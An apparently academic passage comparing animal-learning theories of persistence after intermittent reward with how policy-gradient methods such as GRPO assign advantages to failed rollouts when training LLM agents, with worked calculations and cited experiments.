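Some experiments have found less persistence after intermittent reward than after consistent reward. *Affective–associative two-process theory* compares two studies with similar designs and conflicting results. In Kruse and Overmier's study, rats heard one of two sounds and had to press a different lever for each. Correct presses were always rewarded after one sound and rewarded half the time after the other, and the rats persisted longer with the sound that had brought intermittent reward. In Svartdal's study, people saw one of two colours and had to enter a sequence of button presses in reverse. The rule was the same for both colours, but correct answers always brought feedback for one and only sometimes for the other. People persisted longer with the colour that had always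 brought feedback.

A computer model in the same paper reproduces both results by treating the expectation of no reward as a cue for a specific response. For the rats, this expectation became linked to the lever that delivered food only half the time. Once food stopped altogether, the rats expected no reward after either sound. This drew them to that lever, which is partly why they abandoned the one that had always delivered food. In Svartdal's task, the expectation led to the same response under both colours, so it gave the partially rewarded colour no advantage.

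This explanation keeps an important part of Amsel's theory by linking anticipated failure to one response instead of to effort in general. But it can't account for every case, because the pigeons tested by Seitz and colleagues had only one key to peck and still showed the effect.

### Behavioural momentum

In John Nevin's theory of behavioural momentum, the rate of responding corresponds to the speed of a moving object, and the rate of reward in a situation corresponds to the object's mass. A heavier object is harder to stop, so behaviour should last longer where rewards have been plentiful, whether or not the behaviour itself earned them.

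In a 1990 experiment by Nevin, Tota, Torquato and Shull, pigeons pecked for food on the same schedule under red and green lights, but under red they also received free food every 15 or 30 seconds on average. They pecked more slowly under red, but their pecking lasted longer there when the experimenters fed them beforehand or stopped all food. The free food had weakened the connection between pecking and eating but made pecking harder to stop.

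On its own, this idea predicts the reverse of the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Nevin's equation for extinction therefore includes a second way in which losing reward disrupts behaviour:

log10(Bt/B0) = −t(c + d·r)/r^0.5

B0 is the response rate before extinction, and Bt is the rate after extinction has lasted for time t, often measured in sessions. The reward rate during training, in rewards per hour, is r. The constant c is the disruption caused by ending the connection between responding and reward. The constant d scales the disruption caused by the change in the situation, which is greater when more rewards have disappeared. The square root of r in the denominator represents the strengthening effect of past reward. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives a longer version of the equation for treatments that reward an alternative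 behaviour, and without those rewards it reduces to this one.

Under the equation, either the leaner or the richer schedule can produce more persistence. With c = 1 and d = 0.001, the richer one does. The rate of decline is (1 + 0.06)/7.75, or about 0.137, at 60 rewards an hour and (1 + 0.24)/15.49, or about 0.080, at 240. After one session the animal still responds at 73 per cent of its earlier rate on the leaner schedule and 83 per cent on the richer one. After five sessions the figures are 21 and 40 per cent.

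If d = 0.1, the rate of decline is (1 + 6)/7.75, or about 0.90, on the leaner schedule and (1 + 24)/15.49, or about 1.61, on the richer one. After one session, responding has fallen to 12 per cent of its earlier rate on the leaner schedule and 2 per cent on the richer one. The leaner schedule now produces more persistence, as in the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

The decline is slowest when r equals c/d. With d = 0.001, that rate is 1,000 rewards an hour, far above the rate on either schedule, so more frequent reward still increases persistence. With d = 0.1, it is only ten an hour, which both schedules exceed, so more frequent reward reduces persistence.

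This flexibility makes the theory difficult to test unless researchers estimate c and d separately. The equation also has no term for individual failures, so two schedules with the same number of rewards per hour should produce equal persistence even if one involves many failed attempts and the other none. This prediction matches the results from the mice in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments but not those from Harris's rats.

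Clinicians have used behavioural momentum theory to plan treatments that stop severe problem behaviour from returning. Kranak, Falligant and colleagues (2025), in *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice*, found seven studies from 2014 to 2024 that used this theory or a newer rival to plan treatment. In three of them, the planned treatments were more effective and lasted better than treatments designed without a model. Two studies found little difference between treatment lengths, and another found no reliable difference between rates of reward for the alternative behaviour. Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, combined 24 data sets to examine four strategies based on the theory, including a lower reward rate for the problem behaviour before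 treatment.

Kranak and colleagues note that researchers have recently scrutinised the theory's limitations. In Resurgence as Choice, a newer rival theory, behaviours compete according to their relative value, which changes over time. An old behaviour can return because its alternative has become less valuable, so the explanation depends partly on what else the animal can do.

### Working out which situation applies

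The time-tracking program by Redish and colleagues, mentioned earlier, belongs to a family of models in which a learner tries to infer which hidden state it is in. Training and extinction can take place in the same box with the same lever, but pressing the lever produces food only during training. A learner that recognises the difference can store separate expectations for each. After continuous reward, the change to extinction is abrupt, and the learner soon decides that a new state has begun. After partial reward, extinction resembles training, so the learner keeps applying its old expectations.

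These models also explain why an extinguished response can return quickly. In them, the animal stores two states, and extinction doesn't erase the first, so the animal can switch back to it instead of relearning the response.

*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* tested this idea in rats. The rats first learned that a tone came before a shock, then heard the tone 24 more times. One group received no more shocks. Two other groups received five more, which became less frequent for one group and more frequent for the other. All groups ended with nine tones without a shock. A day later the rats received two shocks without a tone, and the next day they heard the tone again. Rats whose shocks had gradually become less frequent froze in fear for 32 per cent of the tone, compared with 54 per cent after ordinary extinction and 56 per cent after shocks that had become more frequent. Both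 groups with extra shocks received the same number, so the total cannot explain the difference between them. The researchers proposed that gradual change led rats to revise their old expectation of a shock instead of treating the tone without shocks as a new, safe situation.

That experiment changed how extinction proceeded, so it supports the general mechanism more than this explanation of the partial reinforcement effect. It still suggests a further test, because if partial reward makes extinction harder to tell apart from training, responding should also be less likely to return after extinction ends.

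*A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* (Cochran and Cisler, 2019) describes a later model that reproduces the partial reinforcement effect in simulation. The learner keeps a prediction for each possible state and a degree of belief in that state. After every outcome, it shifts its belief towards the states whose predictions had the smallest errors and updates those predictions most. If even the best predictions have been poor for long enough, it adds a new state.

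The model also tracks the typical size of its errors, and its equations suggest why partial reward would slow the change. If a reward counts as 1 and its absence as 0, a learner rewarded on half the trials predicts about 0.5 and is usually wrong by 0.5, so a missing reward is an ordinary error. A learner rewarded on every trial predicts about 1 and is rarely wrong by much. If its typical error has shrunk to 0.1, a missing reward produces an error ten times that size, which is strong evidence for a different state.

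This approach's predictions depend on what the learner uses to identify a state. When an experimenter mixes the two signals in one session, the time since the last reward is the same for both, so a learner that relies only on that time should not treat them differently. A learner that tracked each signal separately could produce Rescorla's result. An animal that remembered an earlier state with uncertain rewards could return to that state after a period of continuous reward, which would explain the results of Jenkins and Theios. Researchers would need to specify in advance what the learner remembers, because otherwise they could choose memories that fit almost any result.

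### Learning not to respond

Seitz and colleagues propose that an animal learns two opposing tendencies. Rewarded pecks strengthen a tendency to peck when a signal appears, and unrewarded pecks strengthen a tendency not to peck. Both develop during training under partial reward, but under continuous reward the tendency not to peck stays at zero until extinction begins.

In the model, each tendency has a maximum strength of 1, and every update closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, 0.02 for a rewarded peck and 0.0015 for an unrewarded one. Inhibition therefore grows quickly at first and more slowly later. A continuously rewarded pigeon starts extinction when inhibition grows fastest, whereas a partially rewarded pigeon has already been through much of that growth.

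However, smaller increases in inhibition do not automatically produce a slower relative decline. Suppose the tendency to peck is at its maximum of 1, and inhibition is 0 for one signal and 0.4 for another. The net strengths are then 1 and 0.6, and an unrewarded peck reduces each by 0.15 per cent of its value. Any difference in relative decline must come from other parts of the model. One is probably that a simulated bird that pecks less also has fewer unrewarded pecks to learn from.

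The pigeon experiment tested whether persistence depends on the bird making the unrewarded response itself. Four pigeons learned to peck a key while coloured rectangles appeared on a screen. Pecking produced food on every trial with some colours and on a quarter of trials with two others. For one of these two, the key disappeared on trials without reward, so the bird saw the colour and got no food but could not peck the key without reward. Amsel would still expect persistence because the bird could be frustrated, and Capaldi because it could remember getting no food.

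Responding declined more slowly for the ordinary partially rewarded colour than for a continuously rewarded one. For the colour with the missing key, it did not decline significantly more slowly than for the continuously rewarded one. This supports the proposal, but a study of only four birds is weak evidence that those two rates of decline were equal. Seitz and colleagues also measured the decline relative to the first day of extinction, when pecking surged for the continuously rewarded colour and the colour with the missing key. They acknowledge that these surges account for much of the effect. The missing key may also have made unrewarded trials look like a different situation.

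In the model, inhibition keeps growing over long training, so an animal should eventually stop responding even while partial reward continues. Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that real animals keep responding. They also make a testable prediction that the partial reinforcement effect should disappear if the experimenter restores the reward after extinction and then stops it again, because continuously rewarded animals will also have learned inhibition during the first extinction.

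### What each theory requires of a learner

Learners with quite different abilities could show the same persistence. For example, a learner without emotions could not persist for Amsel's reason, but it might persist for Capaldi's if it could remember its recent outcomes.

| Theory | What persistence depends on | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rewards (Gallistel and Gibbon) | Number of expected rewards missed | An estimate of the usual reward rate and a memory of how long reward has been absent |
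| Frustration (Amsel) | How often reward has followed anticipated frustration | An emotional state that nonreward produces and that can become a cue |
| Sequential memory (Capaldi) | Number and length of failure runs that ended in reward | A memory of recent outcomes that lasts until the next attempt |
| Behavioural momentum (Nevin) | Rate of reward in the situation and the disruption when it ends | A recognisable context associated with reward |
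| Hidden states (Redish and colleagues; Cochran and Cisler) | How closely extinction resembles training | A memory of recent outcomes and stored expectations for different situations |
| Inhibitory associations (Seitz and colleagues) | Unrewarded responses made during training | Separate lasting tendencies to respond and not to respond, with no memory of particular outcomes |

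## Whether a failed attempt acts as nonreward or as punishment

A missed reward and a punishment can affect behaviour very differently. Pineño (2004), in *Differential Effects of Nonreinforcement and Punishment in Humans*, gave people two cues that each led to reward on only some trials. On the other trials, one cue led to a neutral outcome and the other to an aversive one. People responded strongly to the cue with the neutral outcome and much less to the cue with the aversive one.

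A failed rollout usually scores 0, like a lever press that earns no pellet, but it can still act as a punishment. The training program updates the weights using the rollout's advantage, and this update can make the agent's actions less likely, as a punishment would, or leave them as likely as before. The effect depends on the training method and on how the other rollouts did.

### How a score changes the model

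Most current methods belong to a family called policy gradient. The policy is the model's probability of choosing each possible action, given all the text so far. After a rollout, the program changes the weights by

Δθ = η · A · Σ ∇θ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here θ is the weights, η is a small step size and A is the advantage. The action at step t is a_t, the text up to that point is s_t, and π is the probability the model gave that action. Moving the weights in the direction ∇θ log π makes the action more likely, and the sum adds these directions over the whole rollout. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an update of this form for agents whose only reward is a final 0 or 1.

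A positive advantage makes the actions more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) notes that the advantage also sets the size of the change. In the simplest methods, every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. If an agent finds the right file, reads the right function and then makes a wrong edit, a negative advantage makes all three actions less likely.

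The raw score can therefore be misleading. If a developer scores failures −1 instead of 0, the advantages stay the same under the usual version of GRPO. It subtracts the group's average from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, which cancels any shift or stretch in the scale.

A failure can even have a positive advantage. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that this happens under graded scoring whenever a failed rollout scores above its group's average. Suppose all eight rollouts fail, but one earns 0.4 for passing four of ten tests while the others earn nothing. After dividing by the group's standard deviation, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had passed every test.

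A negative advantage lowers the probability of what the agent did and shifts that probability to other actions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the other actions gain in proportion to how likely they already were. Suppose that after a failed test an agent has a 60 per cent chance of rerunning it, a 30 per cent chance of editing the code and a 10 per cent chance of reporting that it is stuck. It reruns the test and the rollout fails. In the paper's simplified version of the update, the scores behind these probabilities change in the proportions −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. Editing gains three times as much as reporting because it was three times as likely before.

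If the agent had been 99 per cent likely to rerun the test, the same penalty would have lowered that score by only about 0.01. A strong habit of retrying is therefore hard to remove by penalising failed retries.

### One pass in eight attempts

The methods differ in how they choose the baseline. Take the earlier example of eight rollouts of one task, of which one passes.

With no baseline, the advantage is just the score. The pass gets +1 and the failures get 0, so the failures have no direct effect on the weights. This case is the closest match to nonreward.

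When one of eight rollouts passes, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the pass gets 0.875/0.331, or +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.331, or −0.38. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general values for one pass among n rollouts as √(n−1) for the pass and −1/√(n−1) for each failure. With 32 rollouts, these are +5.57 and −0.18. *NGRPO* (2025) reports 2.47 and −0.35 for a group of eight, which matches a standard deviation calculated with n−1 instead of n in the denominator.

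The leave-one-out method compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other seven. If only one of the eight passes, it gets 1 − 0, or +1, and each failure gets 0 − 1/7, or about −0.14.

Other methods train a critic, a second model that predicts the reward from the text so far. If it predicts 0.125, the pass gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The prediction can also change during the episode. If it falls to 0.02 after a series of failed tests, an action taken at that point gets only −0.02 when the episode fails, so an accurate critic would hardly penalise retries in an episode that was already lost. Wang and colleagues warn that critics are hard to train accurately on long tasks and need a lot of memory, which is one reason developers often use group comparisons instead.

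| Method | The one pass | Each of the seven failures | Each failure if all eight fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | +1 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Critic predicting 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 at first, later near 0 |
| Batch-wide baseline of 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The zero in the first row and the negative numbers below it can lead to the same learning on average, even though the zero looks like nonreward and the negative numbers look like punishment. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. This holds because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so making successful actions more likely already makes the others less likely.

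For example, suppose the model can use method A, which always passes, or method B, which always fails, and it uses A one time in eight. With no baseline, the single pass raises the model's score for A by 1 × 7/8, or 0.875. With a baseline of 0.125, the pass raises it by 0.875 × 7/8, or 0.766, and the seven penalised failures raise it by another 7 × 0.125 × 1/8, or 0.109. The total is again 0.875, because the penalty on failures makes up for the smaller credit given to the pass.

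Liu and colleagues object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail. In the example, it multiplies the advantages by about three, compared with two for a task on which half the rollouts pass.

The penalty for a failure under GRPO also grows as failures become rarer. If a fraction p of the group passes, each failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1−p)). This is −0.38 when one in eight passes, −1 when half do and −2.65 when seven in eight do. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as accuracy improved during training, there were fewer failures and their advantages became more negative.

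The training program penalises a failed rollout according to how far its reward falls short of the expected reward. In this respect, the failure is more like frustrative nonreward, which depends on an animal expecting food, than like a shock, which hurts whatever the animal expects. However, the expected reward is only a number in the program, and the agent does not experience the shortfall.

### When every attempt fails

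When every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are all zero under both the leave-one-out method and GRPO. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that other parts of the update can still remain. One example is a penalty that some developers use to keep the model close to its original version.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight rollouts that all failed the same problem. Four used up their allowance of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) without running any code. A fifth ran out after one failed attempt to run code. The other three used all eight permitted turns and settled on a program with the same kind of mistake. Under GRPO, none of this would affect the weights, so the model would be just as likely to use up its allowance the next time.

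If the baseline is instead averaged across a batch of tasks and half of all rollouts pass, the baseline is 0.5, and each rollout in the all-fail group gets an advantage of −0.5. A critic that predicts 0.125 gives −0.125 at first, but the penalty almost disappears once the critic learns to predict failure on this task.

But an equal penalty for every attempt does not, on average, change which method the model prefers. Suppose methods A and B now both fail, and the model again uses A once and B seven times. The penalty on A lowers its score by 0.5 × 7/8, or 0.44. The seven penalties on B raise the score for A by 7 × 0.5 × 1/8, which is also 0.44, so the changes cancel. In a real group the mix varies by chance, so the model shifts a little towards whatever it happened not to try, but these shifts average out over many groups. A rollout that stopped early and reported the problem would get the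 same −0.5 as the rest, so the penalty does not train the model to prefer stopping.

An agent's behaviour on a task it always fails can still change, because training on other tasks changes the same weights. Nguyen and colleagues express the effect of an update from one task on another as the advantage multiplied by a measure of how similarly the model treats the two. In their mathematics experiments, learning to solve some problems made correct solutions to others less likely. Accuracy on a single try improved, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell below its starting level after about 300 training steps. An agent's behaviour on impossible tasks could similarly come mostly from what worked on possible ones.

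### Long failures and unfinished ones

GRPO as first published averages the update over the tokens in each response, so the penalty per token for a failure shrinks as the response gets longer. A failure with an advantage of −0.38 gets a penalty of 0.00038 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but 0.000038 if it is 10,000. Short passes also get more credit per token than long ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this leads models to give shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

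Liu and colleagues tested the argument by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO and a corrected version without the divisions by length and standard deviation. Responses became longer under both as rewards improved. Under ordinary GRPO they kept getting longer even when the improvement slowed, and wrong answers on the test problems were substantially longer than under the corrected version. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older method that uses a critic, although the published formula for PPO does not include it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends the corrected version when models write longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate.

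The size of the effect is less certain. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 grade-school mathematics problems grew from an average of 281 tokens before training to 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct answers stayed at about 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because passes and failures contribute about equally to each update, in opposite directions. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of each response as a whole.

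For agents, the division has two opposing effects on persistence. It weakens the penalty for a long failure, but also the credit for a long episode in which the agent made mistakes, repaired them and passed. Pu and colleagues were more concerned about the second effect, because an agent can learn from those episodes how to recover. They instead average over all the agent's tokens in a batch, which gives each token equal weight regardless of episode length.

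Which effect is stronger may depend on how often the agent passes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that under this division, low accuracy leads to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones. This could be mistaken for a partial reinforcement effect, because an agent that rarely passed during training could go on longer than one that passed often just from how the program averages tokens. An experiment comparing the two agents would have to remove the division first.

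An agent that reaches its limit on tokens or turns before finishing normally scores 0, like any other failure. Some developers mask these unfinished rollouts, leaving them out of the weight update. The argument for masking is that the agent may have been close to a correct answer, so a 0 may be a poor measure of its work.

Suppose that of the eight rollouts, one passes, three finish with a wrong answer and four reach the limit. If the program masks the four but keeps their scores in the average, each wrong answer gets −0.38. If it removes them before taking the average, the pass gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Both methods penalize wrong answers but not rollouts that reach the limit. Reporting that the task seems impossible would normally be penalized too, because it counts as finishing without a pass. Masking could therefore encourage an agent to use its whole budget, for reasons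 unrelated to how often it was rewarded.

### Training on failures alone

If failures acted only as missing rewards, a model trained only on failures should learn nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training a model with 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They scored correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1. One version learned only from its correct answers and another only from its wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one try and at least once in 256 tries.

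| Training | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |

The model trained only on wrong answers did about as well on a single try as the one trained with GRPO, and it kept all of its original coverage, meaning the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries. The model trained only on correct answers lost some coverage because it concentrated on solutions it had already found. Coverage followed a similar pattern on a harder set of competition problems, at 46.7 per cent for the untrained model, 43.3 per cent for the model trained on correct answers and 53.3 per cent for the model trained on wrong answers. On a single try at these harder problems, the model trained on correct answers did slightly better than the one trained on wrong answers, solving 11.6 per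 cent compared with 10.0 per cent.

In a second model, with 4 billion parameters, learning from wrong answers raised single-try accuracy to 94.0 per cent on the first test, while learning from correct answers brought no improvement. Zhu and colleagues also got good results by training on both kinds of answer but giving correct ones a tenth of their usual weight.

These results show that penalising a failure can have a greater effect than withholding a reward. The penalty didn't make the models give up. It shifted probability from the wrong answers to other answers that already had a reasonable probability, and it had no further effect once a mistake disappeared. If agents learn in the same way, penalising failures might make them try a wider range of methods. However, the study tested single answers to mathematics problems and did not measure how long a model would continue after an error.

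Training a model to imitate failed attempts, rather than penalizing them, can also help. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a model imitated 19,000 long worked responses with wrong answers. It outscored a standard model of the same size by 31.67 points on a mathematics competition, though it did 5 to 10 points worse than a model that imitated responses with correct answers. Wrong responses often contain good steps, including attempts to check the work and try another approach, and a penalty on the whole response also penalizes those steps.

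Both experiments used penalties or examples that did not depend on comparing rollouts within a group. Several newer methods try to make GRPO learn from all-fail groups. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that such groups made up more than a third of its training data, and it reweights the failures by how confident the model was. *NGRPO* adds an imaginary pass to every group before calculating the advantages. In a group of eight failures, the average reward becomes 1/9 and each failure gets an advantage of about −0.33. When one of the eight passes, the imaginary pass lowers the real pass's advantage from 2.47 to 1.76 and strengthens the penalty on each failure from −0.35 to −0.50.

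*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between a model's relative performance and the share of problems on which all its rollouts failed. This doesn't show that the information lost on those problems causes poor performance, because a weaker model will also have more problems on which every rollout fails.

Other researchers look for a success instead of penalising the failures. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a stronger model choose a point in a failed episode and write several short continuations from there. The original model then takes over, and it learns from the continuations that sometimes led to a pass. In tests on software tasks, an agent with 8 billion parameters learned to solve 18.9 per cent of the tasks it had failed at first, compared with 8.1 per cent with GRPO. On a separate test of real software bugs,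 the agent solved 11.2 per cent before training, 15.9 per cent after GRPO and 25.7 per cent after the new method. Pu and colleagues instead sample more rollouts of each task, so that at least one is likely to pass.

### Shocks and empty goal boxes

In 1964 Brown and Wagner reported that learning to persist through punishment also made rats persist through nonreward, and vice versa. Rats trained with occasional shocks kept running longer when food stopped, and rats trained with occasional empty goal boxes kept running longer when shocks began.

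Linden (1976), in *The effect of intensity and frequency of intermittent punishment in acquisition*, varied how often rats found no food or got a shock. His 84 rats made six runs a day down a straight alley. For ten days, some rats found no food on two, three or four of the six runs. Others found food on every run, but on two, three or four of them they got a 0.1-second shock, at 150 or 175 volts, just after picking up the pellet. A control group got food on every run and no shocks. Then the food and the shocks stopped for all the rats.

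All nine groups with shocks or missing food persisted longer than the control group. The table ranks them from most persistent (1) to least persistent (9).

| Event during training | On 2 of 6 runs | On 3 of 6 runs | On 4 of 6 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No food | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Food and a 150-volt shock | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Food and a 175-volt shock | 5 | 8 | 9 |

More frequent nonreward produced more persistence. Three milder shocks a day produced more persistence than two or four, and more frequent strong shocks reduced persistence. Linden found no reliable differences among the three lowest groups, or between the fourth and fifth.

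The shocked rats had received a pellet on every trial before extinction, so they should have noticed its absence as quickly as the control group did. Slowness to notice that food had stopped is therefore a poor explanation for their persistence. Linden favoured Amsel's explanation, in which a rat learns to run while anticipating something unpleasant and then keeps running when it anticipates frustration. This learning should carry over best when the two feelings are similar, which could be why frequent strong shocks increased persistence less. In an earlier experiment, shocks of 125 volts were too weak to slow the rats down and did not increase persistence.

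Shocks may increase persistence even when they don't depend on what the animal does. In *Prolonged, unsignaled, inescapable shocks increase persistence in subsequent appetitive instrumental learning*, Chen and Amsel (1977) gave rats a long series of shocks that the rats could neither predict nor avoid, and these also increased resistance to extinction.

### Whether the distinction changes the prediction

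In rats, both nonreward and punishment can increase persistence, so calling a failure a punishment would not reverse the prediction. It would make the prediction less certain, because persistence rose steadily as nonreward became more frequent but fell as strong shocks did.

But we can't learn much about negative advantages from these experiments. A rat feels the shock and can anticipate the next one, which is essential to Linden's explanation. A negative advantage changes the weights after the episode has ended and leaves no event that the agent could later anticipate or remember. Unlike adding a shock to the runway, then, changing a failure's advantage from 0 to −0.38 gives the agent nothing unpleasant to get used to. The error messages it reads during an episode are a closer counterpart to the shock, and they are the same whichever baseline the program uses.

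An agent's persistence depends more on how failed attempts compare with stopping than on whether they are penalised. Suppose four of the eight rollouts stop after the first error and report that they are stuck, while the other four keep trying and one of them passes. Under GRPO, the advantages total −1.51 for the rollouts that stopped and +1.51 for those that kept trying, even though three of the latter failed. With no baseline, the totals are 0 and +1. Training favours continuing in both cases, although only GRPO penalises the failures.

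A failed attempt punishes trying only if stopping scores higher than failing. If the developer scored a pass 1, an early stop 0 and a failed attempt −1, the group's average would be −0.25. Subtracting that average, before any division, would give the four rollouts that stopped a total advantage of +1 and the four that kept trying a total of −1, so the same eight episodes would teach the agent to stop.

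## Working out the schedule a training run delivers

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the schedule in advance, but nobody directly chooses an agent's schedule. How often an episode earns reward depends on how hard the tasks are and how good the model is, and the training program then ignores some of the results. To find the schedule, a researcher has to decide what counts as a response, measure how often that response earns reward, and work out which results change the weights.

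### What counts as the response

An agent may act dozens of times before it gets a score. Pu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to operate simulated everyday apps by writing code, and its episodes averaged 42.5 turns. Suppose an agent takes 40 turns and makes five separate attempts at a solution per episode, and passes 5 per cent of its episodes. It then averages one pass per 20 episodes, 100 attempts or 800 turns, so the same run can look very lean or only moderately lean depending on which unit we count.

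The training method usually determines which unit to use for the training schedule. Most methods give every action in an episode the same advantage, so the episode is the natural unit. Turns and attempts are still the right units for measuring how long an agent continues within an episode.

*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also gives some credit to single actions. When an agent books a flight, for example, the final check may look at the booking, the price and the route. The method traces each of these to the action responsible and adjusts that action's advantage. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded 81.7 per cent of the time in a simulated online shop, compared with 56.8 per cent under GRPO. But the method makes no adjustment when the episode's overall advantage is close to zero, so under a pass-or-fail score the model learns nothing extra from all-fail groups.

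It is harder to decide whether the response is trying the task or solving it correctly. The children whom Segers and colleagues rewarded for every correct answer still answered wrongly, and so earned nothing, on about a quarter of their trials. This was continuous reinforcement because only a correct answer counted as the response. By that definition, an agent is on continuous reinforcement if every correct solution passes the check, even if it finds one only 2 per cent of the time.

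Correct solutions get partial reinforcement only when the check or the equipment malfunctions. Pu and colleagues report that similar runs levelled off at a success rate of about 47 per cent while server faults silently corrupted the environment, and reached 73 to 74 per cent after repairs. They could not determine how much of the difference came from scoring good work as failure. Agent training is a lean schedule only under the looser definition, which counts every episode as a response and takes the success rate as the share of episodes that pass.

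### Which groups reach the weights

If each rollout of a task passes with probability p, all n rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 2 per cent, this is 85 per cent for a group of eight and 27 per cent for a group of 64. All n pass with probability p^n. The chance that a group contains both passes and failures is therefore

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

Pu and colleagues call this the task's signal coverage. Under GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, only these mixed groups produce advantages other than zero.

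Leaving out the groups that don't update the weights changes the effective success rate. At a 2 per cent success rate, 100 groups of eight contain 800 rollouts and about 16 passes. About 85 of the groups have no pass, so the passes all fall in the remaining 15, which contain 120 rollouts. The success rate in those 15 groups is about 13 per cent, nearly seven times the rate in the full sample. With groups of 64, the equivalent rate is about 3 per cent, so larger groups produce a leaner schedule from the same tasks.

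| Episodes that pass | Coverage, groups of 8 | Success rate in mixed groups of 8 | Coverage, groups of 32 | Success rate in mixed groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 13% | 28% | 4% |
| 2% | 15% | 13% | 48% | 4% |
| 5% | 34% | 15% | 81% | 6% |
| 20% | 83% | 24% | over 99% | 20% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% | over 99% | 50% |
| 95% | 34% | 85% | 81% | 94% |
| 99% | 8% | 87% | 28% | 96% |

A mixed group of eight has between one and seven passes, so its success rate is between 12.5 and 87.5 per cent. Plain GRPO never delivers continuous reward to the weights, because a group in which every rollout passes has no more effect on them than one in which every rollout fails. The animal experiments compare partial with continuous reward. To copy them, a researcher would need to train the continuously rewarded agent by a different method, such as one without a baseline, in which every pass changes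 the weights.

The calculation has to be done task by task. Suppose 19 of every 20 tasks are impossible and the model passes the other one 40 per cent of the time. The average success rate is again 2 per cent, but about 95 per cent of groups of eight now fail completely, and the mixed groups pass about 41 per cent of the time on average.

Pu and colleagues suggest estimating the success rate p on the hardest tasks with a trial run of the untrained model. For a target coverage τ, the chance that a group of rollouts includes at least one success, each group needs roughly ln(1 − τ)/ln(1 − p) rollouts. Coverage of 80 per cent takes about 32 rollouts at a success rate of 5 per cent and about 80 at 2 per cent. They call this a rough minimum, since it treats rollouts as independent and relies on a small sample. A small sample also can't reliably separate hard tasks from impossible ones, because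 a task with a 5 per cent success rate will fail all 32 rollouts about 19 per cent of the time.

None of this applies to a run without groups. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run, which trained a 122-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks using one rollout per task and a critic instead of the group comparison.

### Parallel attempts and the order of trials

The rollouts in a group have no order, so a group with seven failures and one pass differs from the sequence N N N N N N N R, from which, in Capaldi's theory, a rat would learn to continue after seven failures. The program updates the weights only after all the rollouts have finished, and listing the pass first would leave every advantage the same. The model also has no memory of one rollout during another, so none of the failures can become a signal that a pass is coming.

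At every step, Pu and colleagues ran all 90 training tasks 32 times each and then updated the weights once. Over 90 steps, the model attempted each task 2,880 times, but its weights changed only 90 times. A task's history in this run is therefore an ordered series of 90 pass counts, each out of 32.

Yang and colleagues trained their model for about three passes through 15,000 tasks, with one attempt at each task per pass. Three attempts are too few to form a schedule for a single task, so any schedule existed only across the whole pool of tasks. For each update, they started 560 rollouts, kept the first 512 to finish and cut off the rest. They acknowledge that this creates a mild bias against the longest episodes. The bias would matter in a study of persistence, because the agent may have kept trying longest in those episodes.

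### Filtering, task selection and partial credit

DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, discards groups with identical scores and samples new ones to replace them. The discarded groups would have had almost no effect under plain GRPO, so removing them barely changes the mix of passes and failures that affects the weights. The replacements keep every update at full size but can require many extra rollouts. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) used this method with eight groups of 24 rollouts per update. In one version of the training, which used checks written by a language model, the program discarded 88 per cent of groups. At that rate, it would have to sample about 1,600 rollouts to keep the 192 needed for an update.

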